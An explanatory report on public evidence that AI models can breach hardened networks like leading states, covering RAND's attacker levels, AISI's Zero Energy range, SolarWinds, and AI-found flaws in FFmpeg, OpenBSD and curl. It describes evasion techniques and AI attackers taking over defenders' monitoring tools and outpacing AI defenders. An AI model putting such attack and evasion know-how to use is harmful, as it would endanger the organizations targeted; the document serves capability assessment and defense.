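# Public signs that AI can breach well-defended systems as leading states do

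## What makes an attack state-grade and a target hardened?

Hobbyists, criminal gangs and governments all break into computer systems. The most capable attackers are the intelligence and military agencies of a few leading states. They can break into professionally defended systems, and they keep most of their methods secret. AI models have started to do some of the same work. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had, without human help, taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

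How close that brings AI to a leading state depends on what such a state can do and what kind of defenses the network had. One hypothetical break-in can introduce most of the computer security terms needed to discuss both.

### From a flaw to a break-in

A law firm's mail server might make a small preview of every picture that arrives. The preview program reads the picture's size from the start of the file, sets aside that much memory and copies the picture in, but its programmers forgot to make it check that the listed size is correct. If a file lists 1,000 bytes and contains 5,000, the extra bytes overwrite whatever the program kept in neighboring memory. This is a *vulnerability*, meaning a flaw in software or hardware that somebody can use to break a security rule. Here, the rule is that strangers who send mail cannot run programs on the server.

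One way to find such flaws is *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Someone who fed the preview program millions of garbled picture files would probably hit on one with a false size and crash it. The crash would only interrupt the firm's previews for a minute, without giving the attacker any further access. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that turns the flaw into something useful to the attacker. Here it would be a picture whose surplus bytes overwrite the stored address of the program's next instruction, so that the server runs the attacker's instructions.

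That picture would probably also fail on a modern server. The operating system shuffles the layout of memory each time the program starts, so the attacker does not know which address to write. The preview program also runs in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps it from opening the firm's mail. Both are *mitigations*, built-in defenses that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. The attacker now needs three flaws: one that leaks the memory layout, the original overflow to take over the preview program, and another in the operating system to get out of the sandbox. An *exploit chain* is a series of exploits used in sequence because no single one gets past all the defenses. Once this chain succeeds, the attacker can read the firm's mail and start looking for a way to reach its other machines.

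The overflow is a *zero-day* as long as the program's maker does not know of it or has not patched it. The same word is used for an exploit that relies on such a flaw. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an *n-day*, which is usually patched but not on every system. If the law firm installs updates once a month, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the maker repaired, and break in before the firm updates. N-days can stay useful for years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND of how to protect trained AI models from theft, gives the example of SamSam, a type of extortion software. Between 2015 and 2018, its operators were still using flaws from 2010 to 2012, and they reportedly made $5.9 million.

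### RAND's five levels of attacker

SamSam's operators did well without any zero-days, so the cleverness of an exploit is a poor guide to who is behind an attack. The same RAND study grades operations by their resources instead. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them six government security specialists and eight senior security staff from AI companies, and sorted operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

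| Level | Title | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional skill | several days | $1,000 | nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 | their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, fewer means but real access |
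| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | all of that, plus access built up over decades |

*State-grade* means OC4 or OC5. The levels describe operations, so one agency can run both kinds at once. RAND estimates that the top nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and that OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

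Each budget covers a specific operation, and an agency that already owns a suitable exploit pays little to use it again. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost an outsider to develop the attack from nothing. The hundred people of OC4 include spies and people who can enter buildings as well as programmers, so an AI model that wrote flawless exploit chains would supply one part of such an operation.

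The scale is least certain at the top, where it matters most here. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. An estimate based only on public cases would therefore be too low. RAND reasonably relied on expert judgment to correct for this, but outsiders can't check the correction.

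### Why AI companies plan for the top two

Commercial security plans often leave out high-priority operations by states. AI companies have a particular reason to include them, which is to protect their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Training is expensive (RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4, a 2023 model), and the resulting weights are stored in files. A thief who copies those files gets the product of the company's computing, data and research, and can run the model cheaply with nobody monitoring its use.

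*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) mainly considers a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. The company's models could then help build better models, which would give rival states strong reasons to steal them or sabotage the work. The draft standard comes from a non-profit task force of security engineers and aims to protect against OC5 operations by 2028 or 2029. It starts with shielded buildings and special hardware because these can't be added at short notice.

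Planning for criminals first and states later can also leave some routes to a model's weights open. Of the 38 routes RAND examined, eight are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company could defend fully against criminals without closing any of the eight.

RAND pairs each level of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which recommends level 4 for models that reach its first threshold for automating machine-learning research. Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI lower, at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), a second-hand account of a Financial Times story. Level 3 is meant to stop organized crime and insiders, and RAND's *Achieving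 AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) treats reaching it as six to 12 months' work. RAND's 2024 study called level 5 impossible at the time. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for purpose-built facilities at that level, though their connectivity would be limited and their software fixed.

Experts disagree about whether any of this would hold against a leading state. Some of those RAND interviewed in 2024 thought level 3 measures were enough against everybody, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

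### Three senses of "hardened"

Security people use "hardened" for at least three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion about AI results. *Hardened code* is a program that its makers and outside researchers have fuzzed and reviewed for years, so its remaining flaws are hard to find. A *hardened device* is a phone, laptop or server with current patches and mitigations, where one flaw is seldom enough to break in. A *defended organization* has many devices and people, and competent staff who watch for intruders and can remove them. A *hardened target* in the full sense has current patches and mitigations, and such staff watching it.

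In the law firm's case, an AI model that found the overflow others had missed in ten years of fuzzing would have beaten hardened code, but it might have produced only a crash. A working exploit chain would beat the hardened server, but it might also set off an alarm within a minute, and a technician would then unplug the machine.

Attackers can also breach an organization without defeating its best code and devices. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, began with an n-day in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch had existed for more than two years. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. If the charge is right, the bugging involved no software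 flaw. Success against a hardened device can still matter a good deal to a careful organization. Attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company, and RAND uses this case to show that firms with a strong interest in security have such weak points too.

AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, falls between the second and third senses. It had separate administration machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers. Help Net Security explains that it had no security team and no other response to an intruder, human or AI. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows mitigations, which did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models therefore beat a well-configured but unmonitored network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies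 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. He said that the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

### What makes a good milestone

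A *milestone* is a public result, specified in advance, that would change a careful observer's estimate of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It has to be specified in advance because almost any impressive result looks like a turning point afterward. A good milestone passes four tests.

A good milestone is **rare when the capability is absent**. It is also **likely when the capability is present**. Together these fix how far the news should move anyone, by the usual rule for updating odds:

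odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result with the capability ÷ chance of the result without it)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a capability exists. If a result would occur 80 percent of the time with the capability and 10 percent of the time without it, seeing that result should raise the observer's estimate to about 67 percent. If the result would occur 60 percent of the time without the capability, the estimate should rise only to 25 percent.

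The second test also governs what silence is worth. With the first pair of figures, failing to see the result should cut the estimate from 20 percent to about 5. For something that states hide well, the chance of a public result might be 5 percent with the capability and half a percent without it. Seeing it would then be strong evidence, but not seeing it moves the estimate only from 20 percent to 19. (All these figures are invented.)

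A milestone should also be **hard to stage**. A company with a model to sell can choose an easy target, give the model undisclosed human help or publish only the best of many runs. Independent control over the target prevents much of this. Thresholds that a developer both writes and judges, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking ability, are weak on this point. Finally, a milestone should be **early**, while there is still time to act on it. This conflicts with the first test. Success on a classroom exercise comes early but proves little, whereas a confirmed AI-run theft from a well-guarded ministry would prove a great deal, but only after the harm was done.

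Zero Energy does well on the first three tests as a measure of whether a model can take over an unwatched company network unaided. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, while the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra от OpenAI решила самую сложную киберзадачу за пять часов*. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and planted no route for the models to find. The NCSC helped review the design. The result is much weaker evidence of state-grade attack, since a model could pass without any skill at staying hidden.

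### Four delays before the public knows

*Indicator lag* is the time between a capability first existing and the public evidence of it. It has four parts.

The first is the delay **until someone tries**. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, UNIAN reports, and its head had expected the defenses to last at least several months more, but the models got through on the first attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra had by then been on public release for about two weeks, with tighter safeguards than the tested version, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra also solved the network. The test therefore gives only a latest possible date for the capability. A failed attempt can also make a capability seem to arrive later than it did, since AISI notes that better tools around the model, more money or a human guide could all improve results.

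The second delay lasts **until the result is verified**. Somebody has to confirm that a reported flaw is real and new, or that a model did, without help, what its operators believe it did. The third delay lasts **until the result may be published**. Researchers who find a flaw usually follow *coordinated disclosure*, telling the maker first and withholding the details until a patch is released or a deadline passes. A state may keep its own operations secret indefinitely.

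The last delay is the time **until outsiders notice**. A published result can go unnoticed in a technical report that few people read. Real attacks often have to be discovered before anyone can report them, because the attacker won't announce them. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

Suppose a model released on January 1 could have written the whole chain against the law firm's server. A researcher first asks it to in April, spends two weeks checking that the chain works, and gives the software makers 90 days to patch. The details come out in mid-July, and the wider public hears of them a month later, seven and a half months after the model's release, even though nobody was slow or secretive. An intelligence agency with the same model could have been reading the firm's mail since January, and the public would learn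 of it only if somebody caught the agency.

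## Which parts of a state intrusion can public AI results reveal?

To read a law firm's mail for months, a state agency needs more than an exploit chain. It also has to choose the firm, learn how the firm's network is laid out, set up servers that nobody can trace to the agency, and get the mail out unnoticed. Public AI results give good evidence about the middle of such a campaign, where the attacker finds flaws, writes exploits and moves from machine to machine. They give much less evidence about staying hidden for months, and almost none about the people, buildings and laws that a state can also use.

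### SolarWinds: almost two years undetected

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that helps organizations manage their networks. Intruders hid a *backdoor*, a secret way to get access, in Orion's updates, which customers then installed. Analysts later attributed the campaign to APT29, a group in Russia's foreign intelligence service.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had used its email and development systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. Investigators could not establish how the intruders first got in, but narrowed it down to a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing, or a deceptive message to an employee. The intruders' tool added the backdoor while SolarWinds' machines were turning the source code into a finished program, so the updates of March to June 2020 went out with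 the company's digital signature. The intruders did not alter the stored source code, where a programmer might have noticed a change.

About 33,000 customers used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed an affected version, according to a company filing reported by Krebs on Security (2020). SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers. The backdoor did nothing on each machine for 12 to 14 days. It then looked for security software and disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The intruders also rented servers in the victim's own country and gave them names copied from the victim's network.

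Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that the SolarWinds attackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing separate tools and servers, and began working by hand inside victims' networks in May 2020. They started their second tool in a way that left no visible link to Orion, so a defender who caught it would not be led to the much more valuable backdoor. In June they removed their code from SolarWinds' build system.

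FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, exposed the campaign in December 2020. By then, about 23 months had passed since the intruders entered SolarWinds, and about seven since they started work on their chosen victims. TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks* records that SolarWinds first traced the suspicious activity to September 2019, and only in May 2021 moved the date to the beginning of that year.

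A public test could measure whether a model can write a backdoor like this one. The attackers' restraint would be harder to measure. They had a possible way into thousands of networks and used it on fewer than 100, but a test that counts captured machines gives a higher score for capturing more.

### Amazon's case of 2025: a careful backdoor and careless targeting

In 2025 Amazon detected an intruder with a different mix of skills. The company's security staff run *honeypots*, decoy systems with no legitimate users, and one of these recorded attacks on a zero-day (a flaw not yet public) in Citrix's remote-access products. *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how the investigation led to a second zero-day, in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which decides who may join a company's network. That flaw gave an attacker administrator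 control without a password.

The intruder had built a backdoor specifically for that Cisco product. It was disguised as one of the product's own components and ran only in memory, so it left few traces on disk. It monitored all incoming web requests, and only someone who knew which hidden fields to include in a request could use it. Yet the same intruder was using both zero-days indiscriminately across the internet, which is how the attacks reached a honeypot.

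Amazon discovered the Cisco and Citrix zero-day attacks in early July and traced them back to May and June, its security chief told CyberScoop (*Amazon pins Cisco, Citrix zero-day attacks to APT group*). The intruder had up to about two months before Amazon noticed, and the public heard of the attacks only months later. Amazon thinks the most likely aim was long-term spying. It has not said how many victims there were or named the intruder, so a state is a reasonable guess but not an established fact.

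The case also shows that an attacker can have some of these skills without the others. Someone who saw only the exploits and the backdoor would have expected a much quieter operation.

### What software does not supply

A state might be able to get the law firm's mail without hacking the firm. It could pay the firm's technician for his password, send somebody into the office at night, or alter a router on its way from the factory. If the state had authority over the company that stores the firm's backups, a legal order might be enough.

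AI may help with parts of recruiting an employee or compelling a supplier, for example by picking out employees who are in debt. But benchmark scores don't show whether an attacker can do either. A model that writes excellent exploits might help a criminal group more than a state, because the group can't use courts or customs officers and depends on the software stages of an intrusion.

### The stages and the evidence for each

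Four kinds of public evidence matter here. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In a competition, teams or programs work on the same targets under common rules. A *cyber range*, such as AISI's Zero Energy, is a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. Incident reports describe what real attackers or badly controlled AI systems were caught doing.

| Stage | What it takes | Public AI evidence that could bear on it | Does a public test measure it? |
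|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Judging which secrets are worth the risk | Incident reports, occasionally | No |
| Reconnaissance | Mapping the target's systems, staff and suppliers | Benchmarks, ranges, incident reports | Partly; simulated companies have no real staff |
| Acquiring exploits | Finding flaws and building working chains | Benchmarks, competitions, published bugs | Yes, better than any other stage |
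| Building covert infrastructure | Servers and accounts that nobody can trace | Incident reports | No |
| Entry | Breaking into an exposed system or deceiving a person | Exploit benchmarks, incident reports | Partly; many ranges start inside the network |
| Moving through the network | Stealing passwords and taking over more machines | Ranges, incident reports | Yes, mostly on unwatched networks |
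| Staying hidden | Escaping both software and people for months | Evasion benchmarks, ranges with defenders | Only for hours |
| Taking data out | Finding the right files and copying them unnoticed | Ranges, incident reports | Partly; usually nobody watches the copying |
| Avoiding attribution | Leaving no reliable trace of who did it | Short exercises, incident reports | Hardly |
| Recruited insiders | Money, trust or pressure | Court cases and incident reports, if AI played a part | No |
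| Physical access | People who can get into the building | Almost none | No |
| Intercepted hardware | Control over a delivery or a factory | Almost none | No |
| Legal compulsion of suppliers | Authority over the supplier | Almost none | No |

Incident reports cover the most stages of an intrusion, but they depend on somebody seeing the attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts catalogued. Users asked for help researching a target's staff, taking security software apart to see how it worked, silently installing a mail plug-in and finding sensitive documents in large collections. A company can recognize such requests when they reach its own model, but a state that runs a model on its own computers leaves no such record.

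The same Google DeepMind team complained that tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, 50 unpublished exercises, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at hiding and avoiding attribution, but in only about 6 percent at exploiting vulnerabilities. The team suggests that the hiding exercises may have been easier because they needed fewer exactly correct commands in a row. The scores suggest that even a weak model knew some ways to hide. But each exercise allowed only 30 commands, so the results don't show whether any model would stay careful for a year.

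In the one larger experiment on attribution, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told an AI attacker to imitate five known state groups in turn. All 20 runs began with the same scanning and password guessing, regardless of the group. When an attack got far enough, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques it used also appeared in the public profile of the group it was imitating. Their paper, *Synthetic APTs*, concludes that analysts will no longer be able to identify attackers by their methods.

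That seems right about methods, but analysts have other clues. In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published the contents of a spy's workstation and attributed it to a North Korean group. *Edge Under Siege*, from the security company TrendAI, argues that the owner was more likely aligned with China and was imitating North Korean methods. He read simplified Chinese without translation tools, stopped work on Chinese holidays and was active on North Korean ones. A model that copies a group's techniques does not reproduce or hide habits like these, and a six-hour test is too short for anyone to notice them.

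### One alarm against many attempts

An attacker who has to complete 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, will complete all of them about 36 percent of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 × … (20 times) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a single failure ends the operation. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, the operation's overall chance rises to 82 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, the attacker needs about 99.5 percent per step, or one failure in 200.

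If the attacker can repeat each failed step once without being noticed, a 95 percent success rate per attempt means each step works 99.75 percent of the time and the whole operation about 95 percent of the time. So the same model could look nearly perfect on a simulated network that allows retries, but fail in most real operations if every mistake alerted the security team.

Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. If a single run succeeds 36 percent of the time, at least one of five runs will succeed about 89 percent of the time. Five runs are a sensible way to learn whether a model can do something at all, but an agency usually wants to know whether an attack will work the first time against a particular ministry.

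Real operations fall between these cases. Many mistakes alert nobody, and the steps are seldom independent, since a model that understands a network will probably get several of them right. The 36 percent is an illustration, not a forecast.

Public ranges have mostly let models make mistakes with little penalty. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes five runs per model, each long enough for many attempts, with partial credit at nine points. In April 2026 AISI acknowledged that the range did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms, and said it could not tell from such ranges whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no security team.

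Adding defenders to a test solves only part of the problem, because a model may go unnoticed either because it was subtle or because the defenders were poor, and one run doesn't show which. Simulated companies also lack the thousands of employees who mistype passwords and install odd programs. In a real company, this activity helps an intruder hide and wears out the people who read the alerts.

Patience is harder still to test. The intruders who breached SolarWinds were inside for about nine months before they tried out their method. A test of that length would need little computing if the model mostly waited, but newer models would have replaced the one being tested before the result came out. Testers can shorten the wait and check whether a model retains its instructions, but the shorter test leaves out events that expose real intruders over a year, such as a server being replaced or a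 new technician reading old logs.

Some retries are realistic, though. In *BypassGym*, Yuan (2026) found that even small models could often get test programs past commercial protection software when told what it had detected. Real attackers also rehearse this way in their own labs, where failures don't alert the target. The workstation in the Phrack leak, for example, held tools for testing against particular protection products. Tests that allow many attempts are therefore a fair measure of preparation, but a misleading one of what an attacker can do once inside the target's network.

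### Can speed replace stealth?

Stealth may matter less for AI attackers than it has for human ones. If a model can take over a network in an hour and the security team needs two hours to react, the alarm doesn't help the victim much. AISI allows for this when it says that an attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" the defenders, in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

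The 20 runs by Balassone and colleagues give this argument some support. Their attacker, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, faced AI defenders with a 30-minute head start. It won all ten runs on a simulated company network. In one of these, the defender noticed the attacker after eight minutes, faster than in any other run, but still lost every machine. The attacker used none of the usual hiding methods, such as encrypting its control messages or destroying evidence, although some of the groups it was imitating are known for them.

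In eight of those ten runs, the attacker took over the defender's own monitoring tool, using passwords that came with the setup. Commands sent through that tool looked like ordinary administration. The attacker therefore gained some stealth, apparently without seeking it, so the runs don't clearly show that speed alone was enough.

On a simulated military network divided into closed-off segments, the same attacker won none of its ten runs. Early detection hardly mattered there because the attacker could not get from one segment to the next. An earlier study by many of the same people found that an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take the military network and four hours to take the company one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) also compared networks with and without AI defenders. Attackers achieved 41 to 100 percent of their goals without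 AI defenders and 0 to 55 percent with them.

Both studies are small and come from a company that supplies AI for security work. Neither had a human defender who could cut the connection, which favors the attacker. Both also predate the models that beat Zero Energy, and those models might have crossed the military network. The studies still support the view that speed helps an attacker in a network with few internal barriers, and that a well-divided network removes much of that advantage.

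An attacker with a 1 percent chance of breaching each of 1,000 companies can expect to get into about ten. A criminal may not care which ten, but an agency that wants one ministry's letters gains little from attacking so many targets. Doing so also exposes the attacker's tools, as it did when Amazon's honeypots picked up two zero-days at once. But that intruder lost only the exploits and, as far as the public knows, stayed anonymous. TrendAI's analysts think the owner of the leaked workstation already treated exploits for firewalls and similar devices as expendable. If AI makes exploits easy to replace, attackers will have less reason to use them sparingly.

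Whether an intruder needs stealth depends mostly on the aim. The SolarWinds intruders wanted to keep reading their victims' email, so being detected in the first week would have defeated that aim however fast they worked. Someone stealing a model's weights needs to succeed only once, and still has the files if the theft is detected afterward. For an AI company, then, a model that can take over a network quickly is already a serious warning even if it is easily detected, provided it could also copy the weights out before defenders cut off its access.

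## What do new bugs in heavily tested code show?

Attackers who treat exploits as expendable need a steady supply of new flaws. Hardened code is the clearest test of whether AI can provide that supply, because years of fuzzing and review should have left few easy flaws.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons why Anthropic searches such code. First, a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported. Second, memory errors like the law firm's overflow are easy to confirm, because a tool called AddressSanitizer flags when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such bugs that an earlier model had found, and all were real.

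### What fuzzers miss

A modern fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program run new lines of code, then tries variations of it. This method works badly when a dangerous input runs the same lines as a harmless one.

FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, had such a flaw. A video frame can consist of several slices, and FFmpeg kept a table of which slice each part of the picture belonged to, with the number 65,535 meaning "no slice yet". If a frame had 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one was also number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty place in the table as part of that slice and write outside its memory. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that produced 60,000 would probably get no signal that it was close to triggering the bug. The numbering conflict dates from 2003. A change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability,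 which fuzzing and review missed for 16 years.

Somebody reading the code could notice that the two uses of 65,535 clash. A language-model *agent*, a model that can run programs and act on the results, searches in roughly this way. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might go wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it either reported a bug with a demonstration or stopped without finding one. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

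### From one SQLite flaw to thousands of reports

In early October 2024, Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, found a memory flaw in the widely used database program SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) presented it as the agent's first real-world discovery. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release, according to SC Media. The agent had started from a flaw the developers had already patched and looked for similar ones. Existing fuzzers had missed the new flaw partly because their setup left out the relevant piece of SQLite, according to TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats*. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer with the right setup for 150 hours of processor time, and it still didn't find the flaw.

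Big Sleep's best-known find, in 2025, was a flaw that attackers already knew about. Google's threat analysts had evidence that somebody was about to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, and the agent used that lead to find it. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-6965 in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Google's *A summer of security* describes this as probably the first time an AI agent directly foiled such an attack. Google gave no details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders can't judge how much the lead helped the agent. The case does show that an agent could find a flaw that real attackers wanted to use.

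AI systems later found flaws in larger numbers. From mid-2025, the security company AISLE used an AI system to find 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, including all 12 fixed in one security release. Some were more than 25 years old. In February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

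On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. At first it gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before others had similar models. Besides the FFmpeg flaw, Anthropic's main example of what the model had found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Computers on a network number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. A new report may remove a gap from the list or add one at the end. If a single report removed the only gap and also added a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new entry to the one it had just deleted, and the machine would crash. A report could do both only if its starting number counted as both before the gap and after the highest byte received so far. This was possible because the numbers eventually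 wrap around, like a car's mileage counter, and OpenBSD compared them by subtraction. A starting number about two billion away from the real ones made both comparisons come out true, and OpenBSD did not check for such a number.

The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and also found several other flaws. Both sums are small beside the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate's operation, so cost alone would not limit this kind of search to states.

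Later in 2026, Google fixed flaws in its Chrome browser in large batches. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) explains that the company uses its Gemini models to find, sort and patch them. In July, Google said AI had fixed 1,072 security bugs (Shah, 2026, *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome*). Antipov (2026), in *Да здравствует ИИ! Google закрыла 1442 уязвимости в Chrome*, puts the total for three releases at 1,442, including a critical flaw that had gone unnoticed for 13 years. The security company XBOW used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find three more flaws in six days for about $40,000, though with considerable expert guidance, according to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*. Google's December 1 update fixed another 229 flaws, 21 of them critical. An Anthropic researcher had reported ten of the critical ones, but PCQuest's *Chrome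 patches 229 security flaws* (2026) notes that Google has not credited Claude with all ten.

### Old bugs, crashes and counts

A flaw's age shows how long it went unreported, which depends on how many people looked and how hard it was to see. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes a 21-year-old conflict between two settings that made a server accept connections from anyone, even though its administrator had configured it to require certificates. The conflict causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect, and perhaps few people had ever tried that combination. For the first SQLite flaw, the failed 150-hour fuzzing run is better evidence of difficulty than age would be, although that is only about six days on a single processor.

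Crashing a program also falls far short of breaking into a system. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker knock a machine offline but not read anything on it, and Anthropic thinks the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in well-fuzzed open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five classes, and completely hijacked the program in ten cases. Two earlier models had managed no hijacks, so the ten are a real advance. Those hijacks, and the working exploits that Mythos Preview wrote for other flaws, are a better guide to offensive ability than the 595 crashes.

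The number of published vulnerabilities has so far been a poor guide to attacks. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and 262 percent in May. Yet Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of vulnerabilities attackers were known to exploit did not grow from year to year. That count includes only detected exploitation, so it provides little evidence about states that are careful to avoid detection.

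Totals also depend on who checks the reports. In April Anthropic could not yet describe most of Mythos Preview's findings, so it offered its contractors' reviews of 198 reports as evidence. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic used these results to estimate that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws. But it had been sending reviewers the bugs it considered most severe, so agreement might be lower for the rest.

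Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of these findings. By November 2, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. The confirmed bugs include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers may never fix because they pose no realistic threat. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals among the 7,349 entries in the dashboard's ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

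The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, reached much lower figures. Mythos Preview's first report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described behavior that curl's documentation already covered. In November, OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends reports to maintainers without human review, reported 45 more. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

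Anthropic's 94 percent and curl's 11 percent differ largely because the reviewers applied different standards. The outside firms mainly asked whether a bug was real, while curl's team, which had recently raised its standard, asked whether it could plausibly hurt a user. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91 percent) identified some real problem, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Curl's standard is more useful for judging offense, because an attacker gains nothing from a bug that cannot hurt anybody.

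### Could small models have found the same bugs?

Two days after Mythos Preview was announced, AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do much of this work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company took the flawed functions out of Anthropic's examples and showed them to eight models, most of them free to download. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a flagship result. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a piece of a word). On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model gave a full explanation, another gave a partial one, and a third called the code robust.

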